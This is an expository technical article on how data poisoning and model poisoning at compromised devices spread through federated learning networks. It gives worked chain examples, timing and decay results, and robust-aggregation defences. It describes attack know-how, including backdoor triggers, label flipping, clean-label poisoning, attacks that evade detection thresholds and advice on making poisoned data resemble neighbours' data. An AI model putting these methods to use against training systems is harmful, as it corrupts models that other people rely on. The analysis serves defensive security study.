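# How data poisoning at a few compromised devices spreads through a federated learning network

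## Devices that train models together, and what data poisoning changes

Federated learning methods train machine-learning models on data kept on the devices that collected them. A phone, a hospital computer or a weather station fits a model to its own measurements and sends out only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Other devices, or a central server, use those parameters in their next round of training. Keeping the raw measurements on each device helps with privacy and can save a good deal of transmission. However, each device uses parameters trained on data it cannot inspect. An attacker who corrupts the data on a few devices changes the parameters they send, which can alter models on devices the attacker never touched.

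The textbook *Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026) uses the weather stations of the Finnish Meteorological Institute as a running example. Each data point describes the weather at one station. The model uses the station's name, latitude and longitude and the time of measurement (the features) to predict the maximum daytime temperature (the label). Each station trains by looking for parameters that give a small loss, which is the average error on its own records. If a station has few records and its model has many parameters, the model fits the noise in those records and predicts badly on new days. Another station along the same coast has recorded similar weather, so its parameters are a useful hint.

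### The network and the local update

Jung represents such a system as a graph called a federated learning network (FL network). Each node is a device with its own local data and local model. An edge between devices i and j means that they can exchange parameters and that their data are similar enough to make the exchange worthwhile. Each edge has a positive weight Aᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions. Designers choose the edges. They might link each weather station to the few nearest stations, for example, while in other applications they estimate from the data which devices resemble each other.

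The distance between two devices is the smallest number of edges on a path from one to the other, and the diameter of the network is the largest distance between any two devices. Five devices in a line have a diameter of 4. Adding an edge between the two ends turns the line into a ring and reduces the diameter to 2.

Training proceeds in update steps, or rounds. In each step every device makes a local update: it looks for new parameters that fit its own data well and also lie close to the parameters its neighbours sent last time. It then sends the result to those neighbours. As a formula, device i computes

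wᵢ(t+1) = the w that minimises Lᵢ(w) + α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖w − wⱼ(t)‖²

Here Lᵢ is the local loss of device i, the sum runs over its neighbours j, wⱼ(t) is the parameter vector of neighbour j after step t, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a vector. The coupling strength α sets how much weight closeness to the neighbours gets relative to a good fit to the device's own data.

The sum has a simpler form. Write dᵢ for the total weight of the edges at device i, and mᵢ(t) for the weighted average of the parameters its neighbours sent. Multiplying out the squares shows that the sum equals dᵢ‖w − mᵢ(t)‖² plus a term that does not contain w, so the device may just as well minimise

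Lᵢ(w) + α dᵢ ‖w − mᵢ(t)‖²

Everything the device receives from the network therefore comes through one average. An attacker elsewhere in the network has to change that average to affect the device, and a defender can protect the device by computing the average differently.

For example, a station's model might be a single number, its forecast of the day's maximum temperature, with the average squared error on its own record as the loss. The record averages 10 degrees. Two neighbours, each with edge weight 1, last sent 12 and 14, so their average is 13. With α = 0.5, αdᵢ is 1, so the station's own record and the neighbours' average count equally and the update gives 11.5. With α = 0, the neighbours have no effect and the result is 10. As α grows, the result moves towards 13.

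When α is moderate, each device ends up with its own model, with parameters pulled partway towards those of its neighbours. If a path joins every pair of devices and α is large enough, the parameters become almost identical on all devices, which in effect train one shared model.

### Servers and peers

In a system with a central server, the server sends the current parameters of a shared model to the devices. Each device improves them on its own data and sends them back, and the server averages the returned parameters. Jung draws this as a star-shaped network, with the server in the middle and one edge to each device.

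The update formula covers both the server and the devices. The server has no data, so its local loss is zero everywhere and the minimiser is the average of the parameters it received. A device at the rim has the server as its only neighbour, so it minimises its own loss plus a multiple of the squared distance from the server's parameters. This is the device's step in FedProx, a widely used server-based algorithm. In FedAvg, which came earlier, each device starts from the server's parameters and takes a fixed number of small downhill steps on its loss. The server then averages the replies of a random subset of devices in each round. Any two rim devices are two edges apart, but one round of a server-based system covers both edges, up to the server and down again.

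Other systems have no server. *DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) describes decentralised federated learning, in which every participant both trains and averages. The devices commonly average using a mixing matrix, a table of weights. Row i lists the weight that device i gives to its own parameters and to those of each neighbour, and each row adds up to one. This average includes the device's own last parameters, whereas Jung's update uses only the device's data and what its neighbours sent.

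### Corrupting the data

A device is compromised if the attacker controls its local data, and clean if the attacker has left its data alone. Data poisoning means changing the training data of the compromised devices. In the update formula, this replaces a compromised device's local loss Lᵢ with a corrupted loss L′ᵢ. The edge weights and α don't change, and the device still follows the training rule correctly, but on bad data.

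Suppose the station's record above has ten readings, and the attacker adds 50 degrees to one of them. The record's average rises from 10 to 15, and the update gives 14 instead of 11.5. This difference of 2.5 degrees is the station's shift, defined as its parameters in the attacked run minus its parameters in the same run without the attack. The shift that a given corruption causes depends on the share of bad data points and, as Jung points out, on the loss function. If the station uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, its data pull the forecast towards the median of the record, which hardly moves when one reading is extreme.

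In classification, where labels are categories, the simplest corruption is label flipping, in which the attacker gives examples of one class the label of another and leaves the examples themselves unchanged. *FLAegis* (2025), a proposal for defending federated systems, notes that the attacker needs control only over the labels, not over the training process. If the labels are certified, the attacker can still use clean-label poisoning, which the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes as leaving the labels correct and making harmful changes to the features that an observer would not notice. Changed labels are generally easier to detect, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), because the label and the example visibly disagree.

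Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack aims at general damage. In one of Jung's exercises, students poison more and more weather stations until the validation error at one untouched station, its error on data held back from training, rises by 20 per cent. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) defines a targeted attack as one that aims at particular mistakes and leaves the rest of the model's performance intact. A backdoor makes the model go wrong only when an input contains a trigger, which is a feature chosen by the attacker. Another of Jung's exercises uses the hour from 03:00 to 04:00 as the trigger, so that a forecast would go wrong only for measurements from that hour. Feng and colleagues distinguish this sort of trigger, which already occurs in the data, from an artificial one, such as a symbol that the attacker adds to a picture.

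Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a backdoor, so experimenters report an attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the wrong behaviour appears. They use the same term for label flipping but calculate it differently. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an experiment on an image classifier, it is the percentage of 500 unaltered circle images that the model classifies as donuts. Relabelling 888 of the 1,381 circle images in the training data brought this rate to 12.60 per cent under FedAvg, and it was still rising late in the 50 rounds. A backdoor with 843 triggered images reached 21.87 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 96 per cent in both cases. The comparison is rough because the two rates use different test images, but label flipping clearly had little effect for an attack that relabelled almost two thirds of a class. Its rate may also include some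 circles that an unattacked model would have mistaken for donuts, so the same run without the attack would be a useful comparison.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites quantitative work in which poisoning with wrong labels was largely ineffective in federated settings, because averaging may dilute the poisoned signal. When a server gives a hundred devices equal weight, a change at one of them enters the average at a hundredth of its size. A device with three equally weighted neighbours takes in a third of a change at one of them. Dilution therefore depends on the network, so a result from a large server-based system does not carry over to a sparse one.

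### Corrupting the parameters instead

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters that a device sends, rather than its training data, so the parameters no longer result from the training rule. Jung describes an attacker who replaces messages on the communication links, while Feng and colleagues describe a malicious participant who alters the trained model before sending it. The effect on the receiving device is the same in both cases.

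One model poisoning attack, which *FLAegis* tests under the name "Little Is Enough", takes the average of the devices' updates and adds noise in each dimension that is small enough to stay below detection thresholds. An attacker who can only change data can't control the update this precisely. The compromised device sends whatever correct training on the bad data produces, and if the temperatures must look plausible, the attacker has limited room to steer the result. Feng and colleagues rate model poisoning as the greater threat because it succeeds more often and is less likely to be detected, and they say that data poisoning is held back by needing many poisoned samples. However, data poisoning has the advantage that someone who checks the compromised device's software, or its messages in transit, will find nothing wrong.

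### Averages that resist extreme values

Corrupted parameters enter a clean device through an average, so many defences, known as robust aggregation, change how the device or the server computes it. Suppose five neighbours with equal weights send the values 11, 12, 12, 13 and 40.

- The mean adds the values and divides by their number, which gives 17.6.
- The median is the middle value after sorting, here 12.
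- The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values at both ends and averages the rest, so that without the 11 and the 40 it comes to about 12.3.
- Clipping moves every value beyond a set threshold back to that threshold before averaging, which with thresholds of 11 and 13 gives 12.2.

Real models have many parameters, and a device can apply these rules to each one separately. Another form of clipping shortens a whole vector when its length exceeds a limit.

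### Timing, size and limits

For any network and any attack, three questions need separate answers: when a clean device is first affected, how large its shift is then, and what limits the shift as training continues. A clean device's first arrival is the first update step at which its shift can differ from zero. Parameters cross one edge per step, so the first arrival depends on the distance to the nearest compromised device. The size of the shift depends on more than the network map, because the update also uses the coupling strength, the edge weights and the clean device's own data. As training continues, clean data at the devices along the way may limit the shift, as may the choice of loss function or a robust average. When devices share a single model, clean devices no longer have separate models whose shifts their own data can limit.

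## Three devices in a chain: when each one is affected

Jung uses three devices in a line to show when poisoning one device affects the others. Edges of weight 1 join device 1 to device 2 and device 2 to device 3. An attacker poisons the data of device 1, which changes that device's next update. The change reaches device 2 one step later and device 3 one step after that. Jung's diagram marks the changed updates without giving numbers, but the numbers are easy to work out by hand if the model is small enough.

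Suppose each device's data consist of one number y, its model is one number w, and its local loss is (w − y)². With α = 1, the local update becomes

new wᵢ = (yᵢ + the sum of the neighbours' last values) / (1 + the number of neighbours)

Devices 1 and 3 have one neighbour each, so they divide by 2. Device 2 has two neighbours, so it divides by 3. All three start at w = 0 and have y = 0, so they stay at 0 without an attack, and any nonzero value is a shift caused by the attack.

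### Lasting corruption and a single corrupted update

The attacker now sets y₁ to 10 and leaves it there. In step 1, device 1 computes (10 + 0)/2 = 5, while devices 2 and 3 stay at 0. In step 2, device 2 receives 5 from device 1 and 0 from device 3, and computes 5/3, or 1.67. In step 3, device 3 computes 1.67/2, or 0.83. Device 1 rises to 5.83 in the same step because device 2 has sent 1.67 back to it.

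The values keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts, approaching limits at which each new value equals the old one. At these limits, w₁ = (10 + w₂)/2, w₂ = (w₁ + w₃)/3 and w₃ = w₂/2, which gives w₁ = 6.25, w₂ = 2.5 and w₃ = 1.25. Device 3 therefore ends up 1.25 away from its correct value, even though its own data and its only neighbour's data are clean.

The result is very different if the attacker corrupts only one update and y₁ is back at 0 from step 2 on. The table gives the shifts of devices 1, 2 and 3 in both cases.

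| Step | y₁ = 10 in every step | y₁ = 10 in step 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 1.67, 0) | (0, 1.67, 0) |
| 3 | (5.83, 1.67, 0.83) | (0.83, 0, 0.83) |
| 4 | (5.83, 2.22, 0.83) | (0, 0.56, 0) |
| 5 | (6.11, 2.22, 1.11) | (0.28, 0, 0.28) |
| 6 | (6.11, 2.41, 1.11) | (0, 0.19, 0) |
| Limit | (6.25, 2.5, 1.25) | (0, 0, 0) |

After the single corrupted update, the shift alternates between the middle of the chain and its ends. From step 2 onwards, it falls to a third of its size every two steps. The zeros in between appear because this update rule doesn't use a device's last value to compute its new one. Someone who checked device 3 only at step 4 would find nothing wrong, although the attack had reached it a step earlier.

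A lasting attack is equivalent to a new single corruption in every step, and because this update is linear, the effects add up. Each entry in the left-hand column is therefore the sum of the right-hand column down to that step. Device 3's final shift of 1.25, for example, is 0.83 + 0.28 + 0.09 and so on. The effect of a single corruption fades, so in this system an attacker has to keep corrupting the device to cause lasting harm.

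A single corruption fades more slowly when the coupling strength α is larger, because devices then follow their neighbours more closely and give less weight to their own clean data. Every two steps, the shift shrinks to a fraction 2α²/((1 + α)(1 + 2α)) of its previous size, which is a third for α = 1 and about 87 per cent for α = 10.

### After the data are clean again

Suppose the lasting attack has gone on until the shifts have settled at (6.25, 2.5, 1.25), and someone then restores y₁ to 0. The next four steps give

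(1.25, 2.5, 1.25), (1.25, 0.83, 1.25), (0.42, 0.83, 0.42), (0.42, 0.28, 0.42)

Device 1 improves at once. Device 2 doesn't improve in the first clean step, because it still uses the 6.25 that device 1 sent before the repair, and device 3 doesn't improve in the first two. The repair thus travels along the chain as fast as the attack did. After ten clean steps, device 2 is still off by about 0.01.

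Jung gives a general guarantee for updates of this kind, although he presents it as a result about how fast training converges. It requires every local loss to be strongly convex, which means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount σ. One step then multiplies the largest distance between any device's parameters and their final values by at most

κ = 1 / (1 + σ/(2αd))

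where d is the total edge weight at the best-connected device. In the chain, σ = 2 and d = 2, so κ is 2/3. Two steps leave at most 4/9 of the largest remaining shift, and the fading to a third found above is within that bound. Once the data are clean, the final values are those of a run that nobody attacked, so every shift must eventually vanish.

Neural network losses are not strongly convex. Many different parameter settings can fit the same data equally well, so clean training that starts from a poisoned model may reach different settings than clean training from scratch. There is still some reason to expect a backdoor to fade. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, Pan and Tang (2026) model how a backdoor spreads and assume that clean local training gradually overwrites the parameters that carry it, because the main task does not need them. In their model, the backdoor fades to nothing unless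 the attacker injects it again. This steady decay is a simplification, however, and they also mention an attack called Neurotoxin, which places the backdoor in parameters that clean devices rarely update. Such a backdoor could last long after the corruption ends.

Training may also end before the shifts have faded much. If the chain had stopped one step after the repair, both clean devices would have kept their full shifts. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for server-based systems that classify road conditions, addresses the same problem. When the server excludes a malicious client, the client's earlier updates remain in the shared model, and every later round of training builds on them. The remedy is to remove those updates and correct the later ones for their absence. The corrections are smaller if the server does this early. The server can only do this if it has kept a record of past updates.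 According to *PDLRecover* (2025), such records are a privacy risk, and earlier recovery methods of this kind were designed for systems with a server, not for fully decentralised ones.

### One edge per step

The timing in the chain follows a general rule. Let s be the step in which a compromised device makes the first corrupted update. A device k edges from the nearest compromised device has zero shift after every step before s + k.

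We can prove this by comparing a run with the attack to a run without it. Both start from the same parameters and use the same random choices, so they are identical until step s. The rest of the proof is by induction on the steps.

- **Step s.** Every device uses parameters from step s − 1, which are the same in both runs. Only the compromised devices have different data, so only they can compute a different result. They are at distance 0.
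- **From one step to the next.** Suppose that after step s + m, only devices within m edges of a compromised device have a shift. Take any device more than m + 1 edges away. It is clean, so its data are the same in both runs. Its neighbours are all more than m edges away, since crossing one edge changes the distance by at most one, so they have sent the same parameters in both runs. The device's own last parameters are also the same. With identical inputs, it computes an identical result. After step s + m + 1, therefore, only devices within m + 1 edges have a shift.

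In the chain, s is 1, so device 2 can't change before step 2 or device 3 before step 3.

The proof assumes only that a device's update depends on its own data, its own last parameters and what its neighbours sent. It therefore holds for any coupling strength, for neural networks as well as single numbers, and for a median as well as a mean. An attacker can't reach a device sooner by making the corruption more extreme or by changing parameters instead of data. The same argument, applied to a run in which the attack continues and one in which someone cleans the data, explains why the repair took two steps to reach device 3.

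Useful information is subject to the same limit, which researchers in distributed optimisation have long used to show how slow training over a network must be. *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) considers a line of devices in which two groups far apart hold the data needed to make progress. Devices can do any amount of linear algebra between messages, but each piece of progress still requires a message to travel the whole distance between the groups. A sparse network therefore slows training as well as delaying an attack.

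Influence measures for clean data follow the same timing. *DICE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much one training example at one device changes the loss at others, by comparing parameters with and without that example's influence. For a device s edges away, it measures the effect exactly s steps later, because the effect takes that long to arrive.

Step counts differ by one between papers. In Jung's algorithm, a neighbour uses a device's new parameters only in the next step. In the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues use, devices train, exchange and average within one round, so corrupted training at one device changes its direct neighbours by the end of that round. Counting exchanges is safer, because a change needs at least k exchanges to cross k edges in either system.

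The rule also limits how many devices an operator has to check or repair after an attack. If the operator discovers a compromised device four steps after its first corrupted update, and no other device is compromised, the corruption can have reached only devices within four edges. Using the rule this way requires knowing when the attack began.

### The diameter

Jung writes that in a connected network the poisoned updates can reach all devices within a number of steps "proportional to the graph's diameter". The one-edge rule gives a more precise number. The farthest devices can first be affected exactly R steps after the first corrupted update, where R is the largest distance between any device and its nearest compromised device. R can't be larger than the diameter.

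The three-device chain has a diameter of 2. R is also 2 if the attacker compromises device 1, but it is 1 if the attacker compromises device 2, because both neighbours are one step away. Unlike the diameter, R depends on where the attack starts as well as on the network.

With a single compromised device, Jung's phrase is still right to within a factor of two. Every device is at most R edges from the compromised one, so any two devices are at most 2R edges apart. R is therefore at least half the diameter, and it can't exceed the diameter. This no longer holds with several compromised devices. In a chain of 99 devices where the attacker controls the second, the fifth and every third one after that, R is 1 and the diameter is 98.

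*Optimal algorithms for smooth and strongly convex distributed optimization in networks* (2017) is similarly loose when it states that a message between any given pair of nodes needs at least as many communication steps as the diameter. This is true of the two nodes that are farthest apart, but not of neighbours, which need only one step.

### When the count changes

An attack never reaches a device that has no path to a compromised device. An operator can therefore confine an attack completely by splitting the network into separate parts, but this also stops useful exchange between the parts.

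Some systems exchange parameters several times in each update step. With q exchanges per step, a change can cross q edges per step, so it takes k/q steps, rounded up, to cross k edges. A round of a server-based system is a step with q = 2. Extra local training between exchanges does not change the timing.

The order of the updates also affects how quickly the attack spreads. The three devices could instead update one after another, each using the newest values it has. If device 1 goes first and device 3 last, one pass along the chain gives (5, 1.67, 0.83), so the attack has already reached all three devices. If they update in the opposite order, the attack takes three passes to reach device 3.

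In an asynchronous system, devices update whenever they are ready and use the latest parameters they have received, which may be old. Jung numbers the moments when at least one device updates and calls them events. A change still crosses at most one edge per event, but several events may happen in the time of one synchronous round, and messages may arrive late. Jung distinguishes two cases. In a partially asynchronous system, no device uses parameters more than B events old, and every device updates at least once in any B events. A lasting change at one device then enters its neighbour's update within 2B events. It takes up to B events before the neighbour can no longer use the old value, and up to B more before it next updates. In a totally asynchronous system, delays can be arbitrarily long, so there is no limit on how late the change can arrive.

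Delays can also stop a brief attack. If device 2 is idle while device 1 sends 5 and then 0, device 2 never uses the 5, and the corrupted update has no effect beyond device 1. But delays slow recovery from a longer attack. In Jung's bound, the reduction κ that a synchronous system guarantees in one step takes 2B + 1 events, or five when B is 2.

A device within reach may also not move at all. A filter such as the median can prevent movement, because the median stays the same when an attack only raises the largest of several values. Two attacks can also cancel each other. If the attacker sets y₁ to 10 and y₃ to −10, device 2 receives 5 from one side and −5 from the other. Their sum is zero in every step, so device 2 never moves, although both of its neighbours are compromised.

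When the attacker raises the value of a single compromised device, as in the original example, every contribution is positive, so none can cancel. In any connected network with this update, each device therefore shifts at the earliest step the rule allows.

### Early arrival and small effect

The step in which a device first shifts does not indicate how large the shift is. If α is 0.01 rather than 1, the attack on device 1 still reaches device 2 in step 2 and device 3 in step 3, but the first shift at device 3 is about 0.001 instead of 0.83. In a long chain with α = 1, a device ten edges from the compromised end first shifts in step 11, by less than 0.0001.

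The first shift can also be a poor predictor of the final one. With α = 100, device 3 first shifts by only about 0.05, because device 1 is tied so closely to its neighbour that it hardly moves in step 1. If the corruption lasts, the shift at device 3 grows to about 3.3, more than twice the final shift under the weaker coupling.

Zhu and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the influence that arrives along a path. It multiplies the weights of the path's edges by factors for the curvature of the loss at the devices in between. The first shift at device 3 has the same structure, 5 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83. They conclude that influence decays exponentially with the number of hops. Their experiments, on a ring of 32 devices, compare the formula with the actual effect of removing data, but only for direct neighbours, so the decay over longer distances is a theoretical result.

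*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports an experiment on networks of vehicles in which the damage from poisoned labels spread over multiple hops and gradually led to classification errors. The experimenters chose some devices and flipped each training label there with a probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They compared classification performance with and without the attack, which measures the size of the damage but not when it first reached each device. Flipping labels could make accuracy appear to improve on devices that classified poorly when trained on their own data alone, so the experimenters poisoned devices that were already accurate.

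## Personal models tied to their neighbours: how large the effect is at each distance

If the attack on the chain lasts, the shifts settle at 6.25, 2.5 and 1.25. These values come from solving a set of equations, one per device. The equations for a larger network have the same form, and solving them gives the final shift at every device without running the training.

### The final state as one equation

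As before, each device has one data value yᵢ, one parameter wᵢ and the local loss (wᵢ − yᵢ)². Once training has settled, wᵢ minimises this loss plus the penalty for differing from the neighbours. The slope of that sum is then zero, which gives

wᵢ − yᵢ + α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (wᵢ − wⱼ) = 0

Collecting the equations of all devices gives

(I + αL) w = y

Here w lists the parameters of all devices, y lists their data, and I is the identity matrix. L is the graph Laplacian, a table with one row and one column per device. Its diagonal holds each device's total edge weight dᵢ, the entry for two linked devices is −Aᵢⱼ, and all other entries are zero. Multiplying L by w gives, for each device, the weighted sum of its differences from its neighbours. For the chain of three, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). With α = 1 and y = (10, 0, 0), the solution is w = (6.25, 2.5, 1.25).

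Jung derives the same equation by starting instead from a single objective for the whole network, the sum of all local losses plus α times the weighted squared differences across the edges. He treats the local updates as one way of minimising this objective.

Because the equation is linear, subtracting the unattacked version from the attacked one leaves the same equation for the shifts, with the change in the data on the right-hand side. The shifts therefore don't depend on the clean data, and doubling the change in the data doubles every shift.

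Solving the equations for general data gives each device's final parameter as a weighted average of all the data in the network. In the chain of three with α = 1, device 3 ends at 0.125y₁ + 0.25y₂ + 0.625y₃. The weight of 0.125 on device 1's data lets device 3 benefit from that data when it is clean, but also exposes device 3 to any corruption in it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so no device's parameter can shift by more than the largest corruption. They are also symmetric, so corrupting device 3's data would shift device 1's parameter by as much as the same corruption at device 1 would shift device 3's.

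### The total shift

Adding up the equations of all devices makes the coupling terms disappear. Each edge contributes αAᵢⱼ(wᵢ − wⱼ) to the equation of device i and the same amount with the opposite sign to that of device j. What remains is

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

The shifts therefore add up to the total corruption of the data, which in the chain is 6.25 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 10 degrees. Device 1 keeps 6.25 degrees and passes 3.75 to device 2, which keeps 2.5 and passes 1.25 to device 3.

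Neither the edges nor the coupling strength can change this total. They only determine how the network distributes it.

| α | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3.84 | 3.23 | 2.93 |
| Very large | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The best distribution depends on how much error the devices can tolerate. If a forecast becomes useless once it is 4 degrees off, very strong coupling keeps the forecasts usable on all three devices, while α = 1 makes the first device's forecast useless. If the threshold is 3 degrees, very strong coupling makes all three forecasts useless.

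Positive and negative shifts can cancel, so the total can be zero even when individual devices are badly off. For example, corruptions of +10 at device 1 and −10 at device 3 produce shifts of (5, 0, −5), which sum to zero.

The simple sum also assumes that all devices give their own data the same weight. Suppose device 3 has four times as many records as the others, and each local loss adds up the errors on all records instead of averaging them. Device 3's loss is then 4(w − y)², and the shifts become (6.09, 2.17, 0.43). They now add up to 10 only if device 3's shift is counted four times. More clean data therefore protects device 3 and helps its neighbour a little.

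A device with no data has the opposite effect. If device 2 only relays parameters, its loss is zero everywhere and the shifts are (7.5, 5, 2.5). Device 3 shifts twice as far as before, so device 2's clean data had been halving device 3's shift.

### Decay along a long chain

In a chain that is long in both directions, the shift falls by the same factor at every edge. Number the devices by their distance k from the compromised one. A clean device has data 0 and two neighbours, so

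(1 + 2α) wₖ = α (wₖ₋₁ + wₖ₊₁)

If each shift is r times the one before, then wₖ = w₀rᵏ. Substituting this and dividing by the common factor leaves αr² − (1 + 2α)r + α = 0. One of the two solutions is greater than 1 and would make the shift grow with distance. The other is

r = (1 + 2α − √(1 + 4α)) / (2α)

The equation at the compromised device fixes the overall size. There, (1 + 2α)w₀ − 2αrw₀ equals the corruption, and inserting r turns the left-hand side into √(1 + 4α) w₀. The compromised device thus keeps a share of 1/√(1 + 4α) of the corruption. With α = 1, r is 0.382 and the share is 0.447. With α = 10, they are 0.730 and 0.156. A corruption of 10 gives these shifts:

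| Distance | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 1.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.14 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Raising α from 1 to 10 reduces the shift at the compromised device and its direct neighbours but increases it at devices two or more steps away. The number of devices that shift by more than 0.1 rises from 7 at α = 1 to 17 at α = 10 and 33 at α = 100.

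When α is large, r is close to 1 − 1/√α, so the shift falls to about a third of its size over √α edges. Quadrupling the coupling strength therefore doubles the reach of an attack.

These numbers change in a finite chain. The shift that would have travelled past the last device stays in the chain, so in the chain of three, device 3 has half the shift of device 2 instead of 38 per cent. The ends matter most when √α is comparable to the length of the chain. In a chain of ten devices with α = 1, a corruption of 10 at one end shifts the device there by 6.18 and the device at the other end by 0.0015. With α = 100, the two shifts are 1.27 and 0.85.

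Branching makes the shift at any one device smaller than in a chain, but leaves more of the total shift far from the source. Suppose every device has three neighbours, the network contains no loops, and α = 1. The shift at a single device then falls to 29 per cent of its previous value with each edge, faster than in the chain. But the number of devices doubles with each edge, so the combined shift of all devices at a given distance falls only to 59 per cent.

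### Weak links and clusters

Lowering the weight of an edge limits how much of the attack's effect can cross it. If the edge between devices 2 and 3 of the short chain has weight 0.1 instead of 1, the final shifts are (6.57, 3.14, 0.29). The attack still reaches device 3 in step 3, but that device's final shift falls from 1.25 to 0.29. Most of the difference is added to device 2's shift, so device 2 is worse off than before.

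Weakening the link as a precaution also deprives device 3 of most of the help it got from its neighbours, even if no attack ever happens. Its own reading now has a weight of 91 per cent in its result, compared with 62.5 per cent before. If all three devices measure the same temperature with independent errors of equal variance, the variance of device 3's estimate is now 84 per cent of that of its own reading, compared with 47 per cent before.

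The trade-off is better if the weak edges run between groups of devices with different data, since little useful information would cross them anyway. Suppose there are two groups of ten devices. Within each group, every pair shares an edge of weight 1, and a single edge of weight 0.1 links a clean device in the first group to a device in the second. With α = 1, a corruption of 10 at another device in the first group shifts the corrupted device by 1.81 and the rest of its group by about 0.9 each. Devices in the second group are at most three edges from the source but shift by only about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a device three edges away in the long chain.

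This follows from the same argument that shows the total is constant. If we add up the equations for the second group alone, the terms for edges inside the group cancel, leaving only the term for the edge across the boundary. The combined shift of a clean group is therefore at most α times the total weight of its boundary edges times the largest shift outside the group. In a bigger group, the same amount is spread over more devices.

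Jung proves a related result for linear models, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. He assumes that all devices in a cluster C have data generated by the same true parameters w*, apart from errors εᵢ in their labels. The final parameters then satisfy

Σ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖² ≤ (1/(αλ₂)) · [ Σ ‖εᵢ‖²/mᵢ + 2α ∂C (‖w*‖² + R²) ]

Both sums run over the devices in the cluster, w̄ is the average of their parameters, and mᵢ is the number of records at device i. ∂C is the total weight of the edges that leave the cluster, and R is the length of the longest parameter vector outside the cluster. λ₂, the second smallest eigenvalue of the cluster's own Laplacian, measures how strongly the cluster's devices are connected to each other. It is zero if the cluster is disconnected, and it is 10 for each of the groups above. Jung uses the result to explain when training finds clusters of similar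 devices, but it also has consequences for attacks.

An attack outside the cluster affects the bound only through R, which is multiplied by the boundary weight. In the example, the bound for the second group is 0.066, while the left-hand side is actually 0.00006, so the bound is correct but very loose. With squared losses, an attacker can also make R as large as they like. More importantly, the left-hand side compares each device with the average of its cluster, not with its correct value, so it would not change if an attack moved the whole cluster by the same amount. The boundary argument above covers this case, but only for the simple one-number model.

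If the attacker compromises a device inside the cluster, the corruption is part of εᵢ. A large αλ₂ then makes the other members move with the compromised device, as in the first group, where all nine clean devices shifted by about 0.9. Dense links therefore protect the cluster as a whole from corruption outside it, but they also spread corruption from any compromised member to the rest.

All this assumes that the weights stay fixed during the attack. If designers estimate the weights from the data, crude corruption can make a device look different from its neighbours and weaken its edges, so a careful attacker has a reason to keep the poisoned data similar to the neighbours' data.

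### Bounded losses and fixed parameters

In the original chain with α = 1, the attack affects devices 2 and 3 only through w₁, the parameter that device 1 sends. Their equations give w₂ = 0.4w₁ and w₃ = 0.2w₁ whatever happens at device 1, so limiting w₁ is enough to limit the damage at the clean devices.

With a squared loss, a more extreme reading always moves w₁ further. This is a particular problem in federated learning. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the victim can't see the attacker's training data, so the attacker doesn't have to make the labels look correct.

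Suppose instead that device 1 uses the absolute error |w₁ − y₁| as its loss, while the other devices keep the squared error. The slope of the absolute error is never steeper than 1, however far away y₁ is. Setting the slope of the whole objective to zero gives w₁ − w₂ = 0.5, and the final shifts are (0.83, 0.33, 0.17) whether y₁ is 10 or 10,000. Device 1 matches its data exactly only if y₁ is below 0.83.

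The cap on the clean devices' total shift doesn't depend on the network either. At the end of training, the slopes of all the local losses add up to zero, because the coupling terms cancel as before. Devices 2 and 3 contribute 2w₂ + 2w₃, and device 1 contributes at most 1 in the other direction, so the clean devices' shifts add up to at most 0.5 for every coupling strength. The same limit would hold with a hundred clean devices. It is twice as high if device 1's original data pulled against the attack, since the attack can then change the slope from 1 in one direction to 1 in the other.

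This protection can fail when the model uses features. If the prediction is w times a feature x, the slope of the absolute error is as large as x. An attacker who can change the features can remove the limit by making x very large, so the device also has to restrict the range of its features.

Model poisoning bypasses the local loss. If the attacker holds the parameter of device 1 at 10, the final state is (10, 4, 2). The shifts now add up to 16, because no training on device 1's data pulls its parameter back. An attacker who controls only the data could produce the same state under the squared loss by setting y₁ to 16, but no reading would produce it under the absolute error.

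Coupling strength affects the two attacks very differently. With α = 10, the data attack with y₁ = 10 shifts device 3 by 2.93, while holding device 1's parameter at 10 shifts device 3 by 7.63. As α grows further, the shift approaches 3.33 under the data attack and 10 under the parameter attack. Strong coupling dilutes corrupted data because device 1's parameter also moves towards its neighbours' parameters, whereas if the attacker fixes device 1's parameter, only the neighbours' parameters move.

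### Decay in general networks

For a general network with strongly convex losses, two earlier results imply that an attack's effect decays exponentially with the number of edges from the compromised devices. The attack crosses at most one edge per step, and each step multiplies the largest remaining distance from the final state by at most Jung's factor κ, which is less than 1.

Suppose training has settled before the attack begins. At the start of the attack, the largest remaining distance in the network equals the largest final shift, and after k steps it is at most κᵏ times that. A device k edges away hasn't moved by then, so its remaining distance is its entire final shift, which is therefore at most κᵏ times the largest final shift in the network. In the chain of three, κ is 2/3, so the bound on device 3's shift is 2.78, compared with a true shift of 1.25.

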